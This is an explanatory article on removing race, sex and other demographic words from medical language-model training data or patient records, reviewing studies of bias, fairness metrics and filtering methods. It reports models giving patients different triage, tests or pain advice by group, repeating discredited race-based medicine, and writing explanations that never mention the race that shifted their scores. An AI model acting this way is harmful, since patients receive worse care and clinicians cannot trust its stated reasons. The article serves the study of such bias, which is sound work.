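# Removing demographic references from AI training data to reduce bias, and what it costs in clinical knowledge

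## What does removing demographic references mean?

Language models in medicine answer patients' questions, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. They learn from very large collections of text, in which words for race, sex, age and other groups appear beside diseases, treatments and remarks about patients. The models learn the links between those words, and some of the links are prejudices. One proposed way to reduce this bias is to remove every *demographic reference*, meaning any word or phrase that states a person's group, such as "Black", "woman", "elderly" or "she". Developers can delete these references or replace them with neutral words, either in the text from which a model learns or in the record it reads about a particular patient. The proposal is controversial because doctors rely on some of the same links to make diagnoses.

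An invented note from an emergency department will serve as an example:

> A 24-year-old Black woman has had severe pain in her back and legs since last night. She has had similar attacks since childhood. She is anxious and keeps asking for stronger pain relief. Her husband is with her.

Without its demographic references the note runs:

> A patient has had severe pain in the back and legs since last night. The patient has had similar attacks since childhood. The patient is anxious and keeps asking for stronger pain relief. The patient's husband is present.

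A doctor who reads the first version will think early of sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder of the red blood cells that causes attacks of pain and is much more common in people with West African ancestors. A less charitable reader may suspect that the patient simply wants drugs. The second version makes both thoughts less likely. It also leaves out the patient's age and sex, so the reader can't see the reason to ask about pregnancy before choosing a medicine. The attacks since childhood still point to sickle cell disease, so a good reader may still suspect it, but with less confidence.

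If developers made the same deletion throughout a model's training text, the model would also be unable to learn, for instance, that sickle cell disease is more common in certain populations, or that clinicians have tended to describe Black patients as difficult.

### How neighbouring words become associations

A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which a program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After billions or trillions of words the model has learned, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* puts it, which words are most likely to occur in different contexts. A model at this stage can only continue a text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller,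 more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers, or clinical notes with the correct diagnosis attached. In *prediction*, the last stage, the internal numbers stay fixed and the model uses them to continue or classify a text it has not seen, such as the note above.

This procedure does not separate facts from prejudices. If "sickle cell" often appears near "African American", the presence of one raises the probability of the other, and the same is true of "non-compliant" and "African American".

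*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo through its training and found that how often a fact appeared in the text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, and counted how often the two terms appeared in the same stretch of training text. It also tested whether a simple linear formula could reproduce the model's step from one term to the other. The formula consistently worked once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in one model, 2,000 times in another and 4,000 times in a third, smaller one. The joint count correlated with the quality of the formula at 0.82, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the counts of each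 term alone.

How the text names things matters too. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on a version of Wikipedia with every mention of a person, place or organisation marked. The models learned facts better when the text named its subject outright than when it used a pronoun or a phrase like "the team". Replacing "Black women" with "patients" therefore hinders learning in two ways, since it lowers the joint count and makes the remaining mentions vague. These experiments dealt with capitals and football clubs, so we can't assume the exact thresholds apply to epidemiology, but the direction of the effect probably does.

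For medicine there are direct counts. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched 1.2 trillion tokens of text, a collection that imitates the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, for mentions of 18 diseases. They recorded a *co-occurrence* whenever a word for race or gender stood within 50 words of the disease. About 43% of disease mentions had a gender term that close, and only 8% had a race term. Among the race terms, those for Black people made up 46%, although Black people are 12% of the US population. (Some of the excess may come from "black" as a plain colour word.)

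*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) also compared such counts with the behaviour of models. It covered 89 diseases and used a set of small models trained only on the Pile, a public text collection. It measured the probability each model assigned to sentences stating that patients with a given disease usually belong to a given group, then ranked the groups by that probability. For the 15 diseases with good US statistics, the models' rankings had almost no correlation with the real ones. They were mostly closer to the counts in the text, especially for gender, but the match was loose. The top-ranked racial group usually differed between the text and the models, and larger models followed the text's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones did.

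Hansen and colleagues found the same mismatch between text and model in GPT-4, which linked Hispanic patients to tuberculosis far more than the text did. They suggest that a model may form such a link indirectly, by associating race with poverty and poverty with illness. If they are right, deleting every sentence that links a group to a disease will not always remove the association from the model.

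### Three places to remove the words

*Corpus scrubbing* deletes or neutralises demographic references in the training text. It changes the textbook sentence "Sickle cell disease is most common in people of African descent", and all others like it, to something like "Sickle cell disease is most common in some people." A model trained on the result never learns the population fact. *Input blinding* leaves the training text alone and removes demographic references from the patient's record instead. The model still learns the population fact, but the blinded record doesn't show whether it applies to the patient.

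Input blinding removes demographic references from the patient records a model is given, while corpus scrubbing removes them from the text it is trained on. If someone asks which prospective parents should be tested for the sickle cell gene, there is no patient record to blind, so a model that normally works with blinded records can answer as well as any other. A model trained on scrubbed text cannot, unless someone supplies a reference work with the question. Input blinding is also easier to reverse, because a hospital can put the patient's group back into the record, whereas reversing corpus scrubbing means retraining the model. However, input blinding leaves the model's stereotypes in place, and they can affect its answers whenever a demographic reference slips through. It may also make those answers less accurate. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023), a study of biomedical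 question answering, predicts that simply masking the input will reduce performance along with bias.

*Representation erasure* alters the model's internal numbers and leaves all the words in place. While a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose that the difference between male and female patients corresponds to one direction in that space. Call the point h and the direction v, where v has length one. The developer then replaces h with

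h′ = h − (h · v)v

which takes away exactly the part of h that lies along v. Nothing further along in the model can then read the patient's sex from that direction, whether the model got it from the word "woman" or guessed it from "husband". An early version of the idea dates from 2016, when Bolukbasi and colleagues used it to take gender out of the stored representations of words such as the names of occupations. The weak point is the supposition. A model may spread information about a group over many directions, or encode it in ways that no single direction captures.

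Experiments often combine these operations, which makes their results easy to misread. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (Minot, Cheney and colleagues, 2021) deleted gendered words from patient notes before dividing the notes into training and test sets, so its classifiers were both trained and tested on stripped notes. But the classifiers were built on language models pretrained on ordinary text, with "he" and "she" intact. An experiment like this tests scrubbing at the fine-tuning stage and provides little evidence about a model whose entire pretraining text has been scrubbed.

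### Race, ancestry, sex and gender

The words targeted for removal refer to several kinds of things. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define *race* in *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) as a "sociopolitical construct conceived to describe and categorize people hierarchically". *Ethnicity* groups people by a shared national or regional background and by common cultural, historical and social experience. *Ancestry* is a person's descent. Geneticists use a narrower term, *genetic ancestry*, which the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) defines as the paths through a family tree by which someone inherited DNA from particular ancestors.

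Race labels track ancestry only roughly. The US government's category "Black or African American" includes people of Nigerian and of Somali descent, but the sickle cell gene is common in Nigeria and rare in Somalia. "Asian" includes people of Japanese and of Indian descent. For such reasons, *Guidance on use of race, ethnicity, and geographic origin as proxies* says that genetic research should stop using race as a substitute for genetic ancestry. It adds that research on unequal access to care may still need to use race. That seems right, since discrimination depends on how other people classify a patient rather than on the patient's DNA.

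*Sex* refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones, and reproductive organs. *Gender* refers to a person's identity, how they express it, and what a society expects of men and women. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (National Academies, 2022) notes that people often conflate the two and warns against using either as a stand-in for the other. Medical records constantly conflate them. The word "woman" in a note may matter because the patient has ovaries. It may also matter because of how clinicians treat women. Minot and colleagues cite research in which men received treatment for coronary artery disease more often than women with equally severe symptoms.

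### Four kinds of association

Training text can link a group to a medical term for quite different reasons, and the case for deleting the link depends on the reason.

Some links between demographics and health are biological or genetic. Sickle cell disease is the standard example for ancestry. There are many such links for sex, which makes it hard to remove references to sex without also removing clinical information. When Minot and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they separated notes about women from notes about men, "hysterectomy" and "scrotum" were near the top, along with "she" and "husband".

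Other links come from social exposure. Asthma is more common among Black Americans, and polluted air and poor housing make asthma worse. The association is real and can help a doctor estimate risk, but race is a proxy for the patient's surroundings. According to the National Academies report, race itself does not cause health differences.

Unequal care leaves a third kind of trace in medical records. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) notes that doctors in emergency departments have been less likely to give Black patients pain relief for acute pain. A model trained on such records to recommend treatment will learn to recommend less pain relief for Black patients, which is bad advice even though the records accurately describe what the doctors did.

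Finally, some links are stereotypes or artefacts of recording, which reflect the writer more than the patient. Adam and colleagues compared nurses' notes from two large hospitals and found remarks that a patient was "very difficult" or "very demanding" more often in notes about Black patients. Mentions of bruising and redness strongly indicated that a patient was White, though there is no clinical reason for Black patients to bruise less; presumably staff overlook bruises on dark skin. A model can also learn such links from general text during pretraining. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) argues that a model that has learned to connect "violence", "resist" and "non-compliance" may carry the connection into its clinical predictions.

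Real cases mix the four. High blood pressure among Black Americans, for example, involves social exposure and unequal care, and researchers still argue over what genes contribute. A model can also exaggerate an accurate link. Hansen and colleagues give the example of lupus, an autoimmune disease that mostly affects women. A model may come to treat it as a disease that affects only women, and then miss it in men. They nevertheless conclude that "simply removing all demographic references would not be beneficial", because some of the associations help doctors fit care to the patient. A program that deletes the word "Black" removes it from both the sentence about sickle cell disease and the sentence about the difficult patient.

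### Fairness and accuracy

Removal is based on an idea known in the study of algorithms as *fairness through unawareness*, the view that a model is fair if it does not receive the protected attribute. This attribute is the group membership on which the model must not discriminate. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, write the idea as f(X, A) = f(X), meaning that the prediction uses the patient's other features X but not the attribute A. In a spreadsheet, this means dropping a column. Free text has no such column, and Minot and colleagues concede that the concept does not translate neatly to it.

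The usual objection concerns *proxies*, features that let a model infer the group without stating it. Xu and colleagues mention zip codes, which are closely linked to race in the United States. The word "husband" in the invented note is another proxy, because most readers will correctly guess the patient's sex from it.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives a thousand patients a risk of 10%, about a hundred of them should have the disease. A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within each group. Suppose a disease affects 4% of one group and 1% of another group of equal size, and nothing else in the record helps predict it. A model without group information will give everyone a risk of 2.5%, which is correct for the whole population but too low for the first group and too high for the second.

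The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a disease whom the model misses. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, point out that missing a serious condition that needs immediate treatment is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the clinic in the last example tests everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 3%. If the model can see which group each patient belongs to, the clinic tests everyone in the first group and finds every case there, but misses every case in the second. If that information is removed, the clinic tests nobody. Both groups then have a false negative rate of 100%, so the rates are equal but no patient is better off.

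*AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When Adam and colleagues deleted the race words from nurses' notes and trained classifiers to tell Black patients from White ones, the best AUC was 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that reports half of every patient's true risk has the same AUC as one that reports the true risk, even though it is poorly calibrated.

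Researchers also compare groups directly. *Demographic parity* requires a model to flag the same share of each group, even if their true disease rates differ. *Equalised odds* requires each group to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate (the share of healthy people wrongly flagged). *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a patient's prediction would be the same if the patient belonged to another group. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that no model can satisfy all such requirements at once, except in special cases.

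## What biases is removal meant to cure?

Counterfactual fairness is easy to test on a language model. A researcher takes a case such as the emergency note above, changes only "Black woman" to "White woman", and submits both versions. If the advice differs, the cause is either the group term or chance, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Much of the evidence for removal comes from such swap experiments. The rest comes from asking models to invent patients or answer general medical questions, which reveals associations they have learned even when there is no real patient to judge.

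### Same patient, different group

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, ran one of the largest swap experiments. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models sometimes changed their advice on how urgent a case was, which tests to order and whether the patient needed a mental health evaluation. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes. Deleting words for race and sex would not remove this income effect. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models also chose urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients labelled Black,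 unhoused or LGBTQIA+, without a clinical reason.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, studied gender in triage, deciding which patients to see first. They used real emergency records to build more than 9,000 pairs of case descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models scored each case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The two scores differed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, with the other three models in between.

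The direction of the changes also varied between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent score about twice as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so about a third more often. Two models had no clear lean, and Nemotron, which changed its scores most, leaned slightly against men. Chance can't explain Gemini's changes, because its score moved in 11.7% of pairs after a gender swap but in only about 0.4% of cases when the researchers submitted the same text twice.

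Developers increasingly combine models into teams, on the theory that discussion averages out individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested in *Disparity Laundering* whether discussion also averages out bias. They built 20 teams, one for each combination of five models and four arrangements of who reads whose answers. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies scored 120 real emergency cases independently, read some or all of one another's answers over two rounds of debate, and passed their scores to a final step that produced one decision. On average, every team triaged the Black versions of patients more urgently than the White versions of the same patients.

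The gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on the five-level index. If each change was a single level, the word "Black" moved a net two to seven patients in a hundred up one level. The 20 results are also not fully independent, because all the teams saw the same 120 cases. But the gap favoured the Black version in 57 of 60 repeat runs and was exactly zero in the other three.

Instructing the final step to be fair made almost no difference, and neither did deleting the race words from its input, because race had already affected the copies' scores that the final step was combining. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Ordinary input blinding, which gives all the copies a description without demographic references from the start, did work. The Black and White versions are then the same text, so the gap is zero by construction, and accuracy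 barely changed.

Wang and colleagues prefer a more elaborate remedy, in which each copy of the model is given a different demographic version of the patient and the final step uses a version that states no group. The difference between the copy given a Black patient and the copy given a White one shrank by 67% to 94% when all five copies could read one another's output, but it often grew when each copy read only its predecessor's.

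A newer experiment, Young and Matthews (2026), *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found almost no such bias in 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This is surprising because doctors have undertreated pain in patients from racial minorities, and one would expect models to have learned the habit from medical text. The models were given descriptions of patients in pain, which sometimes stated race and sex and sometimes only hinted at them through names such as Lakisha Washington and Greg Baker.

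None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by clinicians, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer hardly more often than repeating the same question did. The results for opioids were less precise, and many models offered an opioid to nearly everyone, which left little room for a difference to appear. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's group. Depending on the model and its settings, the White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

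These results conflict less than they seem to. Six differences in the pain audit were significant under a weaker correction applied within each model, and in all six the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings or more opioids, the same direction as in the triage studies. The pain audit's 50 cases are too few to detect a shift that affects a few patients in a hundred, whereas *EQUITRIAGE* had thousands. Triage also forces a choice between neighbouring levels, so a small shift can change the level assigned to a borderline case. Training has probably improved too, since earlier researchers found significant differences with GPT-2 and GPT-3 on cases from the same collection.

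Published studies may make bias look more uniform than it is. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and found that 22 reported bias, but they warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

### Patients who are too typical

In 2024, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write patient cases for 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and sex with US statistics. The share of at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 percentage points in 12 of the 18 conditions. The share of women was also wrong by more than 20 points in 12 conditions. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

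| Model | Conditions with race off by over 20 points | Conditions with sex off by over 20 points | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

So the ability to reason brought no general improvement, and the excess of Black patients grew. (The comparison is a little loose, because the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study and the prompts were not identical.)

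The models' errors about sex consistently favoured the majority sex, which could be because the models were describing typical patients. Someone who asks for an example of a patient with lupus probably wants a typical one, which means a woman. A model that picks the likelier sex every time will write only about women, even if it can also state correctly that men get the disease. This doesn't explain the errors about race, because most Americans with high blood pressure are White, yet the models made too many of these patients Black. They seem to have chosen the group with the highest rate of the disease over the group with the most patients. When Docking and colleagues read a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures. The associations were often true, but the model applied them without accounting for how strong they were.

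Models sometimes associate a disease with one sex when no real association exists. About half of people with heart failure are men, but in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* GPT-4 made 901 of 1,000 invented heart failure patients male. Its successor, GPT-4o, still produced too many men in 73% of the cardiovascular conditions, though by a smaller margin. Larger models aren't reliably less biased either. When seven models wrote artificial health records in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, the larger ones often produced a more uneven split between the sexes.

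These experiments don't show whether a model that invents stereotyped patients also misjudges real ones. It might, because a model that associates heart failure with men could be less likely to diagnose it in a woman. But inventing a case and diagnosing one are different tasks, and a record full of symptoms gives the model much more information than a request for an example.

### Discredited medicine

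Some harmful associations are false statements of fact. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, that physicians had written to bring out discredited beliefs about race. All four models repeated at least some of these beliefs, though not every time. Every model described differences in skin thickness between Black and White people that do not exist. Some of Claude's answers gave biological reasons for a racial difference in pain threshold, while GPT-4 correctly answered in all five runs that there is none. All the models correctly answered that White people do not have larger brains.

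The questions about kidneys and lungs are the most useful for judging removal. The models' answers on how to calculate lung capacity included race only when the question mentioned a Black patient. One GPT-4 answer to such a question put normal values 10–15% lower than for White people. ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers on how to estimate kidney function sometimes included race in the formula even when the question had not mentioned it, and gave false claims about muscle mass as the reason. Removing race from the question could therefore have prevented the lung error but not the kidney error, which came from the models' training.

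These models are now old, and developers have corrected many such answers. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, 2024) put the same questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Its answers rejected the false premises about lungs, brains and the genetic basis of race but, read closely, still showed some of the behaviour that Omiye and colleagues had reported.

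Other associations concern how clinicians describe people. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) examined ClinicalBERT, a small, older model that predicts missing words and was trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "White male" or "Black female", hid a word and compared the probabilities the model gave to candidates such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed". When the patient was Black, the model gave lower probabilities to "requested", "agreed" and "declined", as if Black patients made fewer decisions about their care. But in the notes, "refused" and "requesting" were each about twice as frequent for Black patients as for White ones. Of 32 significant differences in the model's predictions, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies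 in the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias mostly arises within the model rather than from the training data.

The audit is not enough to rule out the training data as a source of the model's associations. Its word frequencies cover all notes about patients whose records list them as Black, but a model learns from the words that appear near "Black" in the text, and a note about a Black patient may never mention race. ClinicalBERT was also trained on general text before it was trained on hospital notes. The samples are small, several differences are only just statistically significant, and the paper gives the number of significant findings as 17 in one place and 32 in another. The audit does support the more modest claim that counting how staff describe each group is a poor way to predict what a model will associate with that group, which is consistent with the loose match between text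 and models in *Cross-Care*.

### The argument for removal

Put together, the evidence suggests an argument:

1. A patient's group is rarely relevant to the decision.
2. Models misuse the information when they have it.
3. Clinicians who read the model's advice cannot see the misuse.
4. Developers should therefore withhold the information.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, accepts the opening claim that demographic information rarely matters to care, at least for race. In *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*, it holds that race is an unreliable proxy for genetic difference and "should not be used to determine clinical care". Much everyday medicine fits this view, since a broken leg needs the same treatment whatever the patient's race. The claim is weaker for sex and false for age, since chest pain means something different at 20 and at 70. Even race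 matters a good deal in some cases, such as sickle cell disease. Anyone considering removal has to weigh the harm in those few cases against the benefit in all the others.

Whether a model is misusing demographic information depends on whether its answer should change with the patient's demographics. In some experiments it clearly should not. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* used 19 cases designed so that the correct care did not depend on gender, race or income. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, White men and White women, but not for Black women or Hispanic patients. At least one of those answers must be wrong, but the researchers saved only the first response to each version, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

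In other cases, an answer that changes with race or income may be correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. Most of the models usually chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White one, and when both children shared a risk factor such as poor sleep, the models chose the poorer child in 40 of 42 decisions. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so the answers follow the *base rate*, meaning how common a condition is in a population. But the researchers also told the models that all other conditions were equal. If the higher rate comes from poverty and poor access to healthy food, two children who are equal in those respects should have the same risk. The right answer depends on why the association exists, which can't be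 determined from the question.

A badly designed swap can also change a model's answers for reasons that have little to do with bias. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a race and a sex to 150 medical exam questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers. But when a question did not open with the patient's age, their program added "45-year-old", even to a case about a newborn. They rightly call the result a stress test. An unchanged answer can also be a mistake. A model that gives a young man and a young woman the same advice about sudden lower abdominal pain has overlooked the possibility of ectopic pregnancy.

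A swap can reveal a real bias without showing which patient received the wrong answer. The triage teams gave the Black version the more urgent score, which might seem to benefit Black patients or correct for past neglect, but Wang and colleagues argue that unnecessary urgency takes up scarce staff and exposes patients to needless tests. Yet when they compared the scores with the levels recorded at the hospital, accuracy was almost the same for both versions. Four of the five models were slightly more accurate for the Black version, because the models tended to underestimate urgency in general. Some of the errors may therefore have been in ranking White patients too low. The hospital's levels are also an imperfect standard, since human triage has its own biases.

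There is good evidence that clinicians cannot see the misuse. A doctor sees only one version of the patient, and the advice usually looks reasonable. Wang and colleagues had two of their models explain their scores in 720 paired runs. The Black and White versions received different decisions in 62 of them, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Few clinicians are trained to look for such patterns. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) notes in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that employers seldom require or test the skill of checking a model's performance across groups. Some misuse is visible, such as a kidney formula that includes race, but a doctor has to know that the formula is out of date to recognize the problem.

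A hospital, unlike a doctor at the bedside, can run both versions of a case and compare the results. It needs to compare pairs because each group's average results can hide a bias. In *EQUITRIAGE*, checking only those averages would have missed DeepSeek-V3.1's tendency to rank women as less urgent, because the model was almost equally well calibrated for men and women. Hidden misuse is therefore a reason to test models before use. It supports removing demographic references only where testing is impractical or finds a bias that has no better remedy.

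If developers do withhold the information, the argument supports input blinding over corpus scrubbing, because all its claims concern decisions about one patient, and those are what blinding affects. When Young and Matthews hid the name, age and gender from Gemini-3-Flash, the share of pairs with different scores fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, and the model's agreement with human triage fell by only 2.3% in relative terms. Blinding cannot fix stereotyped teaching cases or the kidney formula, because the model introduces the group itself in both.

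Removing demographic terms from training data would address those errors, but it needs a broader justification. *The indispensability of race in medicine* describes one from scholars such as Yehudi Webster and K. Anthony Appiah, who would drop racial classification altogether. Webster argues that races have no biological reality and that giving up racial terms would help to fight discrimination. A model trained on text without those terms could not repeat the claim that Black people have thicker skin, but it also could not learn that the claim is false, because the sentences that correct it mention race too.

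## How is removal done, and what has it achieved?

Developers and researchers have tried five main ways of removing demographic information: deleting words on a list, rewriting sentences neutrally, swapping one group's terms for another's, dropping whole documents, and erasing information about the group from a model's internal representations. Most of the experiments are small, and none removed group terms from all of a large medical model's training data.

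### Word lists

The simplest tool is a program that searches the text for a list of terms. A list for gender would contain words such as "he", "she", "man" and "woman", and a list for race would contain words such as "Black", "white" and "Hispanic". The program looks for patterns of characters, which can be written to match "he" only as a whole word, leaving "headache" intact, and to catch shorthand such as "24F" for a 24-year-old woman.

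Rules that delete demographic words by matching text can also remove clinical information. Deleting "white" turns "white blood cells" into "blood cells", which include red ones, and deleting "black" turns "black stool", a sign of bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, into "stool". Programmers can add exceptions, such as keeping "white" before "blood", but clinicians use so many abbreviations that the list of exceptions keeps growing. For example, a rule that deletes a lone "f" for "female" also deletes the "F" that stands for Fahrenheit.

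Intuition is also a poor guide to which words reveal a patient's group. Minot and colleagues compared the words that the general language model BERT associates with gender with those that distinguish men's hospital notes from women's. "Grandmother" ranked 4th for BERT but only 3,571st in the notes, because patients of either sex have grandmothers. "Cervical" ranked 7th for BERT but 18,374th in the notes, probably because it can refer to the neck as well as the cervix. A list based on intuition might well include both words, and deleting them would damage the notes while hiding almost nothing about the patient's gender.

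A hand-picked list of words misses many clues to a patient's gender. Minot and colleagues deleted 20 hand-picked gendered words from about 1,300 hospital documents and trained classifiers to guess the patient's gender from the remaining text. They scored the guesses with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. After one pass through the training notes, a BERT classifier scored −0.06, compared with 0.94 when the words were present. After ten passes, it scored 0.88. The remaining clues were harder to learn, so the one-pass test alone would have made the list seem effective.

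A better filter uses context. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built one for medical words in general, to test whether developers can keep a chosen field of knowledge out of a model. They note that "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, so their classifier labels each token based on the words on both sides of it. A similar classifier could probably distinguish "Black patient" from "black stool".

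The filter would still make mistakes, and even a low error rate leaves a lot of text in a large corpus. If a million passages link a group to a disease and the filter catches 99% of them, 10,000 remain. Merullo and colleagues found that models had reliably formed an association after fewer joint mentions than that, in the low thousands. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 similarly picked up basic French from short quotations scattered through a collection of English documents.

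### Rewriting, swapping and dropping

Neutral rewriting replaces group terms instead of deleting them, which keeps the sentences readable. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, tried it on a model that predicts anxiety in children from notes written at a hospital in Cincinnati. The original model missed anxiety more often in girls than in boys, with a false negative rate 9 percentage points higher on average. The researchers changed names in the training notes to "person1", "person2" and so on, changed "he" and "she" to "they", fine-tuned the model again and tested it on unaltered notes. Accuracy stayed at a little over 60%, but the gap between girls and boys grew by 0.8 points.

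This is probably because the notes differed in more than pronouns. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average and often came from specialist departments such as neurology, whereas girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics. Ive and colleagues had more success with a method that does not use gender. They scored each sentence by how distinctive its words were and deleted the least informative fifth, which reduced the average gap by 27%.

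That average combines very different results for different ages. Among five-year-olds the gap fell from 13 points to 2, but mainly because the model missed 34% of the anxious boys instead of 24%. The share of anxious girls it missed barely changed, from 37% to 36%. Among ten-year-olds the gap widened from 8 points to 14. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task, so the models were weak to begin with and some of these swings are probably noise. The neutral words did not make the model fairer, but the experiment is still one of the few that changed group terms in training text and then measured both fairness and accuracy on a clinical task.

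Rewriting can also be selective. Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, changed only pronouns that referred to someone by occupation, such as "his" for "the surgeon". They had Meta's Llama 3.1 model find the noun behind each pronoun and classify it as a patient, a named person, an author, an occupation or something else. They changed pronouns for occupations to "they" but kept those for patients, because a patient's sex matters in conditions such as ovarian cancer. In a check of 250 pronouns, 94 of the 95 that Llama labelled as occupational were correct, so few patient facts should have changed by accident.

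Schaefer and Roberts ran this procedure on 379,000 abstracts of medical papers from 1965 to 1980, and it altered only 1,400 of them. They trained one BERT model on the original abstracts and another, called MOBERT, on the altered set. Then they removed a pronoun from each of 50 later sentences about physicians, surgeons, doctors, practitioners and nurses, and had both models fill the gap. MOBERT chose a neutral pronoun in 70% of the sentences and the other model in 4%.

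This is a large effect for a change to one abstract in 270, and it suggests that a narrow edit can work if it reaches most examples of the pattern. MOBERT always chose a neutral pronoun for physicians and surgeons, but did so in only 30% of the sentences about nurses, a word that appeared less often in the altered abstracts. MOBERT shows that developers can remove one stereotype about doctors while keeping facts about patients, but Schaefer and Roberts did not test either model on a clinical task, so it is unknown whether patients benefit.

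Swapping keeps the group terms but balances how often each appears with a given disease. For every sentence about a man, a program substitutes or adds the same sentence about a woman, and vice versa. This is reasonable for sentences about programmers or nurses, but in medicine it produces sentences about men with ovarian cysts. Ive and colleagues warn against it because it "may introduce unrealistic symptom profiles". Swapping is also worse than deletion for base rates, because it falsely teaches a model that lupus is equally common in men and women, while deletion only keeps the model from learning that lupus is more common in women.

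Dropping whole documents is a standard way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document. In another, they kept flagged documents in the final stage of training if a classifier judged them harmless.

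Dropping whole documents suits a topic that is concentrated in a small share of the text, but demographic references are widespread. According to Minot and colleagues, "f" or "m" appears in practically every hospital note, so a developer who dropped every note that states the patient's sex would have almost none left.

### Deleting the words that differ most

Minot and colleagues also developed a more systematic alternative to the handmade list. They took notes on intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and ranked every word by frequency, once in the women's notes and once in the men's. Call a word's two ranks r₁ and r₂. Apart from a constant, the word's contribution to the overall difference between the two sets of notes is

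d = |1/r₁^(1/3) − 1/r₂^(1/3)|^(3/4)

Suppose a word is the 8th most common in women's notes and the 1,000th in men's. The cube roots of the ranks are 2 and 10, so d is 0.4 to the power of 3/4, or about 0.50. A rarer word that ranks 8,000th and 1,000,000th has the same ratio between its ranks, but its d is only about 0.09. The words at the top of the list are therefore both common and unevenly used, and deleting them removes the most difference per entry.
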